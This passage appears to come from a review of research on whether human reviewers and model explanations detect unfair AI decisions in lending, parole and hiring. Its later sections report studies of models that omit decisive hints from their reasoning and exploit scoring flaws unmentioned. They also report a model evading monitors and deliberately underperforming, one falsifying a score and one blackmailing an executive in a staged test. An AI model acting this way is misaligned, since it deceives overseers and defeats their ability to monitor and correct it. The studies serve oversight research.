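- Information detection: he must notice the cues. He may overlook a small bar for "postal code" in a crowded chart when he has forty files to finish by evening.
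- Information interpretation: he must understand what the cues mean. He may see the bar and not know that most people who live in that area are Black.

Because a reviewer may notice a problem but be unable or unwilling to act on it, Gaube and colleagues add two preconditions for intervening. The reviewer must have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a suitable intervention with acceptable drawbacks must be available. When they applied their framework to a hiring case, they found that two people were formally responsible for oversight, so each might leave it to the other.

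The framework is a checklist, not an experimental result, and came out of a seminar of researchers from several fields. It is useful here because reviewers in experiments fail at different points on the list.

### Loan decisions with a biased model

Goyal and colleagues ran the most informative experiment. They built a loan-prediction model with either direct bias against women or indirect bias against graduates of women's colleges. They recruited 369 people in the United States through a crowdsourcing site and kept the results of the 350 who were attentive enough. The participants had to predict whether borrowers would repay small loans on time.

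The loans were real ones from the lending website Prosper, but the researchers invented the borrowers' genders and universities. They assigned genders so that 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women repaid on time, to imitate data that reflect past bias. A simple statistical model trained on these data favoured men. In the direct version, the model and the participants were given each borrower's gender, while in the indirect version they were given the university instead.

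Each participant judged ten borrowers, received some information about the model, and judged ten more. Each set had five women and five men. The model predicted on-time repayment for two of the women and three of the men, so its approval rate for women was two-thirds of its rate for men. Some participants saw only the predictions, while others also saw a bar chart of how each feature had contributed to each prediction. Nobody mentioned fairness to the participants until they had finished the first ten.

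Between the two sets, all participants learned that the model had failed the four-fifths test for men and women (the bias disclosure). Some participants in the indirect version also saw which universities were associated with women (the correlation disclosure). The rest instead got a general warning about proxies, with postal codes and race as the example.

The table shows how each kind of help changed two results. The fairness rating is the participants' rating of the model on a five-point scale. Parity is their approval rate for women divided by their approval rate for men, so a higher figure usually means more equal treatment. An asterisk marks statistically significant changes.

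| Help given | Type of bias | Change in fairness rating | Change in parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts, compared with no charts | Direct | −0.89* | −0.13* |
| Charts, compared with no charts | Indirect | +0.11 | −0.10* |
| Bias disclosure, without charts | Direct | −0.29 | +0.09 |
| Bias disclosure, without charts | Indirect | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Both disclosures, without charts | Indirect | −0.42* | +0.06 |
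| Bias disclosure, with charts | Direct | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| Bias disclosure, with charts | Indirect | −0.43* | +0.10* |
| Both disclosures, with charts | Indirect | −0.66* | +0.16* |
| Charts and bias disclosure, compared with neither | Direct | −1.01* | +0.01 |
| Charts and both disclosures, compared with neither | Indirect | −0.46* | +0.03 |

Charts made the direct bias visible. Participants who saw them rated the model almost a point less fair, and more of them gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with it. But their approval rate for women was also 13 percentage points lower than that of participants without charts, while their rate for men hardly differed. With five women in each set, that is about two fewer women approved for every three participants.

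The people who recognised the bias may not have been the ones who followed it more closely, which could partly explain why both increased. In written comments, participants who mentioned gender when judging a woman tended to approve her or give a neutral answer, and many said they were trying to ignore gender. The averages could therefore combine people who resisted the model with others who found its charts persuasive. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations helped people rationalise unfair predictions instead of challenging them.

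The charts did not expose the indirect bias. Participants could see a bar for the university, but the model seemed no less fair to them, and their approval rate for women was 7 percentage points lower. In the terms used by Gaube and colleagues, participants had the information and noticed it, but misinterpreted it. Without charts, they relied on their own impressions of a college, and one had never heard of Kenyon. With charts, some wrote that a graduate of a women's college had not gone to a good college. They had taken the model's penalty as information about the college's quality.

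The charts raised accuracy by about 4 points under direct bias and 2 points under indirect bias, so an experimenter who measured only accuracy would have called them a success. Accuracy rose because the researchers had built a difference between men and women into the repayment figures, which meant that people who followed the biased model were right more often.

Disclosures helped most when participants also had charts. Under indirect bias, receiving both disclosures raised the approval rate for women by 10 points and parity by 0.16 among people with charts. Without charts, the same disclosures convinced people that the model was unfair but did not significantly raise parity or the approval rate for women. These participants also approved significantly more borrowers who would repay late, and their accuracy fell by about 2 points. They knew the model was biased but not which predictions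 to overturn. Conversely, one participant who had a chart but not the correlation disclosure suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but didn't know how to find discrimination in the chart. A reviewer seems to need to know both that the model is biased and how the bias affects the case at hand.

The last two rows of the table, however, show that parity was almost the same for people who had both charts and disclosures as for people who had neither. The disclosures offset the harm the charts did to parity but added little or nothing beyond that. For indirect bias, the estimated gain is 0.03 with a standard error of about 0.04, so the data are compatible with a modest improvement or a slight loss. An employer who wants fairer decisions therefore can't rely on combining charts and disclosures, although the combination does help people recognise the bias.

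People and model together were fairer than the model alone in every condition. This result alone doesn't support human review, because people who disagreed with the model at random would also have produced it. A participant who reversed every fifth prediction without looking at it would approve 44 per cent of women and 56 per cent of men, raising parity from 0.67 to 0.79. Parity also doesn't show whether participants approved the right women. To measure participants' sensitivity, Goyal and colleagues would have had to identify the women whom the model would have approved if they had been men, and compare how often participants overruled it for those women and for the others.

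The effects of disclosure are also less certain than the effects of the charts. Everybody received a bias disclosure before the second set, so there was no control group for measuring how much people would have changed through practice alone. Participants who had just read about the four-fifths rule may have approved more women because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Neither problem affects the comparison between people with and without charts in the first set.

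People who said at the start that they trusted AI systems were less likely to recognise the indirect bias. In the first set, they also tended to make less fair decisions under both kinds of bias. Even after learning of the bias, one participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

### Whether people call a system fair

Many experiments only ask people to rate how fair an AI system is. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 people on a crowdsourcing site to judge a model that predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. They trained it on the Florida data from the COMPAS dispute. One version gave some weight to race, and for another, a program altered the data to remove most of that weight.

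Each participant considered six defendants, made their own prediction about each, and then saw the model's prediction with one of four kinds of explanation:

- Feature influence: how strongly each feature counts in the model, shown with plus and minus signs.
- Demographics: for each category, such as an age group, the share of past defendants who had the outcome that the model now predicted.
- Sensitivity: which changes to this defendant's details would have reversed the prediction.
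- Similar cases: how many past defendants with the same details had the predicted outcome.

Feature influence and demographics are global explanations, which describe the model or its data as a whole, while the others are local explanations, which concern one defendant. Two of each participant's six defendants were borderline cases in which the original model would have reversed its prediction if the defendant's race had been different. After each case, the participant rated the prediction's fairness from 1 to 7.

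Participants rated the borderline cases as less fair than the rest, and the difference was larger with local explanations. This is close to sensitivity in signal detection, since people were separating the cases in which race was decisive from those in which it wasn't. A local explanation can state that a defendant would have got the opposite prediction if he had been white. A plus sign next to "race" in a global explanation shows only that the model takes race into account, so the reader has to work out whether it mattered for that defendant.

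Similar-case explanations lowered fairness ratings in general. That looks more like a change of threshold, as with Ben, although the statistical evidence for it was weak.

Attitudes to race mattered as much as the explanations. About a third of participants considered the use of race in predicting crime fair or were neutral about it, and they did not rate the original model as less fair than the corrected one. They could have understood the explanations and still found nothing to object to. If an experimenter counted every use of race as unfair, these participants would seem to have low sensitivity in a signal detection analysis, even though they were applying a different standard. An employer could address this by telling its reviewers which standard to apply, but not by giving them a better chart.

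Sensitivity explanations appeared to be best at exposing the bias in the original model, but this result is tentative. The relevant statistical test was significant only when Dodge and colleagues accounted for participants' attitudes (p = 0.03, compared with p = 0.66 without that adjustment).

Dodge and colleagues did not let participants overrule the model, so their experiment measures only perceived fairness. An explanation can raise perceived fairness without making the system fairer. Participants who already trusted machine learning became more confident that a prediction was fair when they saw a global explanation.

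### From seeing unfairness to deciding fairly

Goyal and colleagues summarise two other experiments that did measure people's decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues found that explanations highlighting protected features made people see a system as less fair. People who thought it less fair overruled it more often, including when this made the decisions less fair.

In signal detection terms, they had become more willing to object but no better at judging when to. Suppose Herbert sees a bar for "race" on every chart and decides not to trust the system. He might then overrule its recommendation to interview a Black applicant as readily as its recommendation to reject one. His suspicion would be justified, but it wouldn't help him identify which recommendation was wrong.

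Wang, Liang and Yin (2023) studied bidding in a rental housing market. They varied how biased the model's predictions were and whether people saw explanations for them, and found that explanations led people to make less fair decisions. The effect continued after people stopped seeing the predictions and explanations, so they seem to have picked up the model's bias. If this happens at work, an employer that withdraws a biased system may still have reviewers who make similarly biased decisions.

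These results agree with the effect of the charts on loan decisions, and together they give strong reason not to assume that a reviewer who can see the reasons will make fairer choices. They don't show that knowing a system's reasoning is useless, because the reviewers were mostly shown which features mattered and had to work out alone whether each one was acceptable and what to do about it. Baum and colleagues asked for much more, including the role each fact played and whether it strengthened or cancelled another reason.

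### A more hopeful result, and how far chance explains it

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, report that they made people's decisions fairer by showing them charts of how biased the model was between ethnic groups, in which direction, and how much each feature added to the bias. Most charts that explain a model show what contributed to a prediction instead.

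Researchers asked 48 people in the United States, twelve each of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, to grant or deny parole to convicted criminals. They took criminal histories from the COMPAS data, copied each one across Black and white men and women so that the groups had equal rates of reoffending, and added photographs of faces. Each participant made decisions under three conditions: alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a fairness chart. The order of the conditions varied between participants.

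For each participant, the researchers calculated how accurate the decisions were for men and for women, and took the difference. They did the same for Black and white candidates. The average difference was smallest with the fairness charts.

| | Alone | AI recommendation | AI recommendation and fairness chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
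| Accuracy gap by sex, in points | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Accuracy gap by race, in points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap expected from chance alone, in points | 26.7 | 19.2 | 13.7 |

The last row, which is not from the paper, shows the average gap for participants who have no bias and a 60 per cent chance of being right about each candidate. A participant deciding alone judges four men and four women. One might be right about three men and two women, a gap of 25 points. Another might be right about two men and three women. Daish and colleagues count both gaps as 25, so they don't cancel out in the average.

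If a participant judges m men and m women, and X and Y are the numbers of correct decisions about each, the gap that chance produces on average is

E|X − Y| ÷ m,

where X and Y are independent and each follows a binomial distribution with m trials and a 60 per cent chance of success. For m = 4, 8 and 16, this gives 26.7, 19.2 and 13.7 points. The gap shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of decisions, so four times as many decisions cut it by about half.

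The reported gaps follow this pattern closely. They are mostly a little smaller than the chance figures, probably because the calculation treats all candidates as equally difficult. If participants correctly judged 80 per cent of one half of the candidates and 40 per cent of the other half, chance would produce gaps of about 24, 17 and 12 points, very close to the reported gaps by sex. The gaps by race fall slightly more steeply, so the charts may have had a small real effect. But asking people to make more decisions would by itself produce most of the improvement.

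Daish and colleagues foresaw the problem and ran a Monte Carlo simulation before the experiment, generating many artificial data sets at random. They found that the extra variability caused by the different numbers of questions was not significant. That is hard to reconcile with the size of the effect, because with 48 unbiased participants, a fall from about 27 to 14 points is nearly four times its standard error, and a simulation of these gaps should usually detect it. They may have simulated a different measure, such as average accuracy, which doesn't depend on the number of decisions. Varying the order of the conditions doesn't solve the problem either, because the condition with fairness charts always had 32 decisions.

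The same difficulty affects their other measures of fairness, some more severely. When participants decided alone, each saw only two men and two women who had not reoffended. The false positive rate for either sex could therefore only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent, and a single decision could create a gap of 50 percentage points between the sexes.

They also report that the charts made people better at denying parole to the right candidates. The share of denials that were correct (the PPV) averaged 45 per cent when people decided alone and 63 per cent with the charts, while overall accuracy stayed the same. The 45 per cent figure is suspicious. Half of the candidates had reoffended and people were right 60 per cent of the time, so they must have denied parole to more reoffenders than non-reoffenders, which means that more than half of all denials were correct. The average of participants' individual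 percentages can be lower than that if, for example, some participants granted everyone parole and the researchers counted their PPV as zero. A participant is more likely to grant everyone parole in eight decisions than in 32.

A simple check would be to draw eight decisions at random from each condition and recalculate the gaps. The researchers could also have recorded which group came out ahead, so that chance differences in opposite directions would cancel out. They chose not to because real biases in opposite directions would cancel out too. That concern is reasonable, but comparing the results with chance would have addressed it.

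Even if the charts did reduce the gaps, the experiment couldn't show that people had learned to recognise unfair outputs, because it didn't include any. Daish and colleagues simulated the recommendations and balanced them so that they were right half the time for every group. They also generated the charts with random numbers, so a chart that showed a large bias against Black candidates gave no information about whether the recommendation beside it was wrong. They did this to keep control of the experiment, and acknowledge that the results may not carry over to real systems.

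Participants agreed with the recommendations 59 per cent of the time without charts and 57 per cent with them, which was not a significant difference. They correctly identified the amount of bias in a chart 65 per cent of the time and its direction 60 per cent of the time. They found the version with charts harder to use. These results are more informative than the fairness gaps because they don't automatically shrink as people make more decisions. The results suggest that many participants only partly understood the charts and didn't change how much they relied on the system.

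### Reviewers who read a model's reasoning

Participants in the loan and reoffending experiments saw short explanations of simple statistical models. A reviewer who uses a language model may have to read several paragraphs of reasoning before each answer, and the results for charts may not apply to text. Text can make it explicit that a career break counted against an applicant, but it can also make a poor reason sound sensible.

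*Beyond Accuracy* describes two ways a longer, more careful-looking trace of the work behind a recommendation might affect an overseer. A convincing trace might make errors harder to catch, lowering sensitivity, or the extra steps might give the overseer more to doubt, shifting the criterion towards rejection. Both are hypotheses about flawed answers in general. For fairness, a third possibility is that reassuring text makes reviewers less ready to object without affecting how well they can tell fair from unfair outputs.

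Suppose Anna, who flags 70 per cent of unfair rankings and 30 per cent of fair ones, starts reading the model's reasoning and then flags only 50 per cent of the unfair ones. If she still flags 30 per cent of the fair ones, her d′ has fallen from 1.05 to 0.52, and reading the reasoning has made her worse at recognising unfairness. If she instead flags only 15 per cent of the fair ones, her d′ is still 1.04, and reading the reasoning has only made her less suspicious. Her employer could correct the second problem by asking her to flag more cases. In the first case, that request would mostly produce more false alarms, and she might do better without the reasoning.

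## Experiments on whether explanations reveal a model's reasoning

A model's written reasoning can help Anna recognise an unfair ranking only if it includes whatever made the ranking unfair. She can't tell from the text alone whether it does, because an unfaithful explanation can be just as plausible as a faithful one. Researchers have to run experiments on the model to find out.

### How to test whether an explanation is faithful

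The usual test is to change one consideration in the input and see whether the output changes. If it does, the researcher looks for that consideration in the explanation. Suppose a model rejects a woman's application but accepts it when she has a man's name, and its reasoning for the rejection discusses only her experience. The reasoning has then left out something that made a difference. Over many cases,

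disclosure rate = changed outputs whose explanation mentions the consideration ÷ all changed outputs.

Some answers would change even without a hint, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a researcher adds a hint to 1,000 questions with four options each, and 200 answers change to the hinted option. The reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of those cases, so the disclosure rate is 25 per cent. Suppose another 40 answers change to the two other options, about 20 to each. Then roughly 20 of the 200 changes to the hinted option were probably also due to chance. Excluding those 20 gives a corrected rate of 50 ÷ 180, or 28 per cent.

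If a model's reasoning seldom discloses bias, the absence of any sign of bias is very weak evidence that a decision was unbiased. Suppose 20 of every 100 rejections depend on the applicant's sex, and the reasoning mentions sex in five of those 20 and in none of the other 80. Herbert then sees no mention of sex in 95 rejections, 15 of which depend on it. When he reads one of these, he should put the chance that sex was decisive at about 16 per cent, compared with 20 per cent before he read it. If the reasoning does mention sex, he can conclude that the rejection depended on it.

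The test also has a blind spot, since it covers only the considerations that somebody thought to change.

Feature attributions and simplified models need the same testing, because a separate program produces them after the fact. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, conclude that such explanations can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair. In their example, a model approves two loan applicants who are identical except for their group, but the explanations show that debt counted more heavily against one. Either the model or the explanation program treats the groups differently, and the explanations alone don't show which. People can also deliberately make explanations misleading. These objections apply to using an explanation as proof of fairness. An explanation that shows a penalty for women's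 colleges is still a good reason to resubmit the file with another college.

### Hints that models use without mentioning

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of the test on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They gave the models reasoning problems from 13 tasks and added a cue that pointed to a particular answer. Either the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A, or the user suggested an answer. When the cue pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models wrote reasoning that supported the wrong answer. The researchers read 426 of these explanations and found only one that mentioned the cue.

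One social-bias test used ambiguous questions about two people from different groups, with weak evidence about each. The researchers swapped the evidence between the two people. A model that relied on the evidence should have switched its answer. When it chose the same person both times, it had to explain its answers by treating the same evidence as important in one version and unimportant in the other. If these inconsistencies had been random, about half would have matched the stereotype. More than half did, and the explanations didn't give the stereotype as a reason.

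Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked them to. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to work through a problem at length before answering. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested two of these with six kinds of hint, such as an answer suggested by the user or one left in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Both averages include a correction, like the one above, for answers that changed by chance.

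They also trained a model in six artificial settings where it could earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to do so on more than 99 per cent of the prompts, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the flaw less than 2 per cent of the time.

We can't use these rates to predict how often a model would disclose a bias in hiring, because a hint supplies the answer without any need for reasoning, while an applicant's sex is one influence among many. The social-bias test is closer to hiring, but its questions were short and artificial.

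### Hiring prompts with realistic detail

The most direct evidence on hiring comes from *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). In the main experiments, language models read real résumés from information technology workers and decided whether to interview each candidate. The researchers varied the names and pronouns so that the same résumé appeared to come from a Black or a white candidate and from a woman or a man. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between the versions.

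Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. Another explicitly ruled out discrimination in favour of historically disadvantaged groups as well as against them. In a simple setting like those of earlier studies, the instructions kept the gaps close to zero.

Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include. They named a company, such as Meta or General Motors, and added a description of its culture from its careers page. In some versions they also told the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10 per cent. Gaps averaged across the four instructions were up to 12 percentage points. The racial gap for Mistral Small, a model with publicly available weights, rose from 2 points to 11. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9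 points. The gender gaps followed the same pattern but were generally smaller.

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description caused the gaps, but they stayed about the same size when it was deleted. The researchers also couldn't predict when a gap would appear. Asking the three commercial models to give their reasoning before answering removed the racial gap in the Meta setting, and telling them to be highly selective brought it back. An employer who tests one prompt and finds no bias therefore can't assume that a slightly different prompt will also produce none.

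To see whether the models disclosed the bias, the researchers searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. They looked only at conditions with a statistically significant gap, and found no mention of race or gender as a justification. Some of these prompts asked for only one or two sentences of reasoning, which leaves little room for disclosure. But Claude 4 Sonnet, which was trained to reason, wrote at length and still invited Black candidates and women 10 to 11 points more often. The researchers examined its reasoning on 63 résumés for which its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and found no acknowledgement of either.

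In one published example, the model accepted a résumé from "Tamika Williams" and rejected the same résumé from "Todd Baker". In its reasoning for both, the model noted about 20 years of experience, an engineering degree, a military background and poor formatting. For Williams, it judged the experience strong enough to outweigh the formatting. For Baker, it cited the formatting and a lack of experience at a modern technology company as grounds for rejection. A reviewer who read the reasoning for only one candidate would find nothing wrong with it.

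Chance may explain some of the 63 changes, so this pair doesn't prove that race or gender decided Baker's case. The gap across all the résumés shows that race or gender decided some cases, but this appeared nowhere in the reasoning. The gap is also large. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 39 per cent of candidates in this setting, so an 11-point gap between two groups of equal size means acceptance rates of about 44.5 and 33.5 per cent. The lower rate is 0.75 of the higher, below the four-fifths warning line.

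In another experiment, the researchers removed names and pronouns from the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Some versions named Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others named Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly white. The open-weight models again favoured the candidates whose résumés suggested that they were Black.

Karvonen and Marks suggest that chains of thought may be more faithful when a model needs them to reach an answer. A model can't easily solve a hard mathematical problem without writing down some of the steps, but it can reject a résumé first and find a plausible reason afterwards. If they are right, relying on the chain of thought is a particularly bad idea in hiring. However, their experiment compared only Black with white candidates and women with men, usually without a detailed job description in the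 prompt, and used models from 2025 or earlier.

### Editing the model's internal representations

Because instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to stop the models from using race and gender at all. A model's internal state is a set of numbers that changes from layer to layer as the model processes a text. Researchers can treat these numbers as a point in a space with many dimensions, where concepts such as gender often correspond to a direction.

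To find the gender direction, the researchers averaged a model's internal numbers over texts about men and over texts about women, and took the difference, with some rescaling. They did the same for race. For these calculations they used a separate set of short, artificial texts, not the résumés. They then moved every internal state to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction:

v′ = v − Σ (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u.

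Here v is the original state, u is the direction for race or gender, ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along that direction, and b is the midpoint. For example, if texts about women average 4 on the gender direction and texts about men average 2, the midpoint is 3. Résumés at 4.2 and 1.9 would both move to 3, and everything unrelated to that direction would stay the same. The edit applies to every layer and every word.

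On the four open-weight models, the edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all of them. It also shrank the gap on the anonymised résumés, although the researchers had found the race direction without using any colleges. This suggests that the models were probably treating the college partly as a sign of race, which statistics on their decisions could not have shown. If they had preferred Howard to Georgetown only because of prestige or location, removing information about race should have made little difference.

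The edit had side effects. The table compares each model before and after the edit on a general knowledge test and on the share of candidates invited to interview in the realistic setting.

| Model | Knowledge test, before | After | Candidates invited, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
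| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the last two columns mainly to correcting the bias, but that can't be the whole explanation for Gemma-3 12B. If two equally large groups are 12 points apart and both end up somewhere between their original rates, the overall rate can move by at most 6 points, but this model's rate rose by 13.5. The edit therefore also made it more lenient towards everyone, and an employer would have to check whether it still chose the right people.

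A small gap, like equal selection rates, can hide unequal treatment of individuals. The researchers could check for this in their data because every résumé appears in both versions.

Employers who use a commercial model through a website or an app can't make such an edit themselves, because it requires access to the model's internal states.

### Classifiers that behave identically on the available data

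Karvonen and Marks knew which biases to look for and could test for them by changing a name. Marks had earlier described a harder problem in *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers* (2024). Suppose everyone in a company's records who succeeded as a manager is a man with an engineering degree, and everyone who failed is a woman without one. A classifier that uses the degree and one that uses sex will give the same answer for everyone in the records, so measuring accuracy on those records can't show which one the company has.

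In Marks's terms, two classifiers C₁ and C₂ are behaviourally identical on a set of data if

C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every input x in that set.

The task is to work out which classifier will be right on a wider range of cases, including those where the classifiers disagree. The investigator may examine their internal states but doesn't have known answers for any cases where they disagree. In the strict version of the problem, she has no such cases at all.

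Most fairness audits are easier than this. The company could make up an application from a woman with an engineering degree and submit it to both classifiers, just as a reviewer could tell the two scorers apart by changing the college. Marks is more concerned with situations where nobody can tell which answer is right. A method that works under his conditions would still help an auditor who can submit altered files but doesn't know what to alter.

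### Finding and removing gender from a classifier of professions

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried such a method on a simple case in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to build a classifier that told professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could classify every training example correctly by detecting gender alone.

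Single numbers inside a model seldom have a clear meaning, so the researchers used a tool called a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the model's internal state x as a sum of more interpretable parts:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

Each v is a direction that ideally corresponds to one concept, such as female pronouns, and f is how active that feature is in the text. Only a few features are active at a time. The constant b is the same for every text, and ε is whatever the tool fails to capture.

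Their method, called SHIFT, then has four steps.

1. Find the features that matter. The researchers estimated how much the classifier's performance on the training biographies would change if they set each feature to zero. This gave them 67 features.
2. Judge whether each one is relevant. A person looks at the passages in which the feature is most active and the words that it makes the model more likely to produce. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. One, for example, promoted words associated with women in women's biographies.
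3. Remove the irrelevant features by setting them to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the original biographies without those features.

They measured the result on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A classifier that relied only on profession would match people's gender 50 per cent of the time. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on whichever of the four groups it classified least accurately.

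| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier had mostly learned to detect gender. After the removal and retraining, it was about as accurate overall as a classifier trained on balanced data, although the researchers had given it no examples of male nurses or female professors. For comparison, they used the balanced data to find the 55 neurons in the model most responsible for detecting gender, and removed them. That classifier identified the profession correctly only 75.5 per cent of the time, and its accuracy for the worst group was 41.5 per cent.

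For fairness, the second step is the most important and the least reliable. Marks and colleagues point out that the person judging the features doesn't need to know in advance what the unwanted signal is. But in this experiment the researchers had built the gender problem into the data, so they knew what they might find. Pronouns are also easy to recognise. A feature that responds to the names of women's colleges would be harder to spot, and people in the loan experiment missed that proxy.

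One reader of Marks's post objected that the features may have been easy to interpret because the passages came from a large, general collection of text, which would include male nurses and female professors. Marks replied that he would expect to interpret them about as well from the original biographies. Someone who sees a feature respond only to female pronouns might wonder whether it does so only when they refer to nurses, but that would be strange for a model to learn.

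He is less optimistic about features that are very similar. If one classifier looks for true statements and another for statements that intelligent people believe, he expects the second step to fail, because a person looking at examples could not tell the two features apart. Similarly, in hiring, a feature that responds to career breaks could reflect a concern about out-of-date skills or act as a proxy for motherhood, and the passages that activate it would look the same either way.

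The autoencoders also failed to capture 1 to 15 per cent of the variation in the model's internal states (the remainder ε), and a bias in that remainder would not appear among the features.

### Later work on internal features

Researchers have since used the biographies task to test new tools. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) remapped the classifier's features with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduced CircuitLasso, which selects features by training a simple classifier that may use only a few of them. CircuitLasso matched or slightly exceeded SHIFT's accuracy on professions and kept the match with gender near 50 per cent, while using fewer features and much less computing time. That makes it more practical, but the task has only two professions and an obvious confusion with gender, so it can't show whether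 anyone would recognise a subtle proxy.

Researchers also disagree about when such methods are worth the effort. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* argues that they are unlikely to beat ordinary machine learning when developers have suitable training data. On this view, a developer who can collect biographies of male nurses should do that instead. The methods become useful when the data are missing or nobody can judge the outputs reliably. Data are often missing in hiring, because employers don't see how rejected applicants would have performed.

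Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internal states is unlikely to convince others unless the model's behaviour supports it. The essay concerns AI systems that work against their developers, but the same standard makes sense for discrimination. The hiring and biographies experiments both meet it because removing the suspect information changed the models' decisions, whereas showing only that a model represents race internally would not be enough.

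### Chains of thought in newer models

The chain of thought has not become a more dependable guide as models have become more capable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has lower "monitorability", meaning how well someone can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading its reasoning, than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors on sabotage tasks.

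OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. But the model's system card, which *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes, also reports a decrease in monitorability on the company's standard evaluations. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

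None of these results measure fairness. Sabotage usually takes planning, which a model may have to write down, whereas a bias in screening résumés may never appear in its written reasoning. The disclosure rate in the 2025 hiring experiment was already zero, so it could not fall further. Astra's results do make it harder to hope that better models will disclose such biases on their own. They also suggest that an employer could hide bias unintentionally by telling a model with good control over its reasoning not to mention protected characteristics. The model may then leave them out of its written reasoning without making fairer decisions.

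### Reading concepts that a model does not write down

OpenAI concludes from its results that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced one candidate, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For any point in a model's processing, it lists words that the model's internal state at that point makes it more likely to write, immediately or later.

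To build the lens, they measured how a small change in the internal state h at layer ℓ affects the final layer, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h_final ⁄ ∂h_ℓ.

Multiplying an internal state by J estimates the state's typical effect on the final layer, and the model's output step can translate that estimate into words. The averaging separates what the model is generally disposed to write from what matters only in a particular sentence.

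The words the lens shows often name something that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, gives the example of a model asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens shows "spider" before the model answers "8". If the researchers replace the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answers "6", so the "spider" pattern helped produce the original answer.

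Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to look for misconduct. While Claude Opus 4.6 was falsifying a performance score, the lens showed "manipulation". In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised a staged scenario. When the researchers removed the patterns for such words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13, so an unwritten concept had affected the model's behaviour.

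In a model with a hidden objective, the lens regularly showed the words "reward" and "bias". The model had learned to exploit flaws in the programs that score models during training, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and "bias" referred to these flaws rather than to social bias.

The J-lens looks promising for studying models' hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks used an older technique, which the J-lens refines, in an exploratory analysis of models that gave their reasoning. They found signs of demographic features in the later layers, but drew no firm conclusion because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis.

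The lens lists single words without showing how they relate to each other, which matters particularly for fairness. If it showed "female" while a model screened April's résumé, that might only reflect the word "she" in the résumé. Herbert would still not know whether April's sex counted for her, against her or not at all.

The lens also misses much of a model's processing, which doesn't go through the patterns it reads. Anthropic estimates that these patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced the internal pattern for "Spanish" with "French", the model named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Without these patterns, a model could hardly do multi-step reasoning, but it could still judge whether a text was positive or negative about as well as before. Screening a résumé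 may be closer to judging whether a text is positive or negative than to multi-step reasoning.

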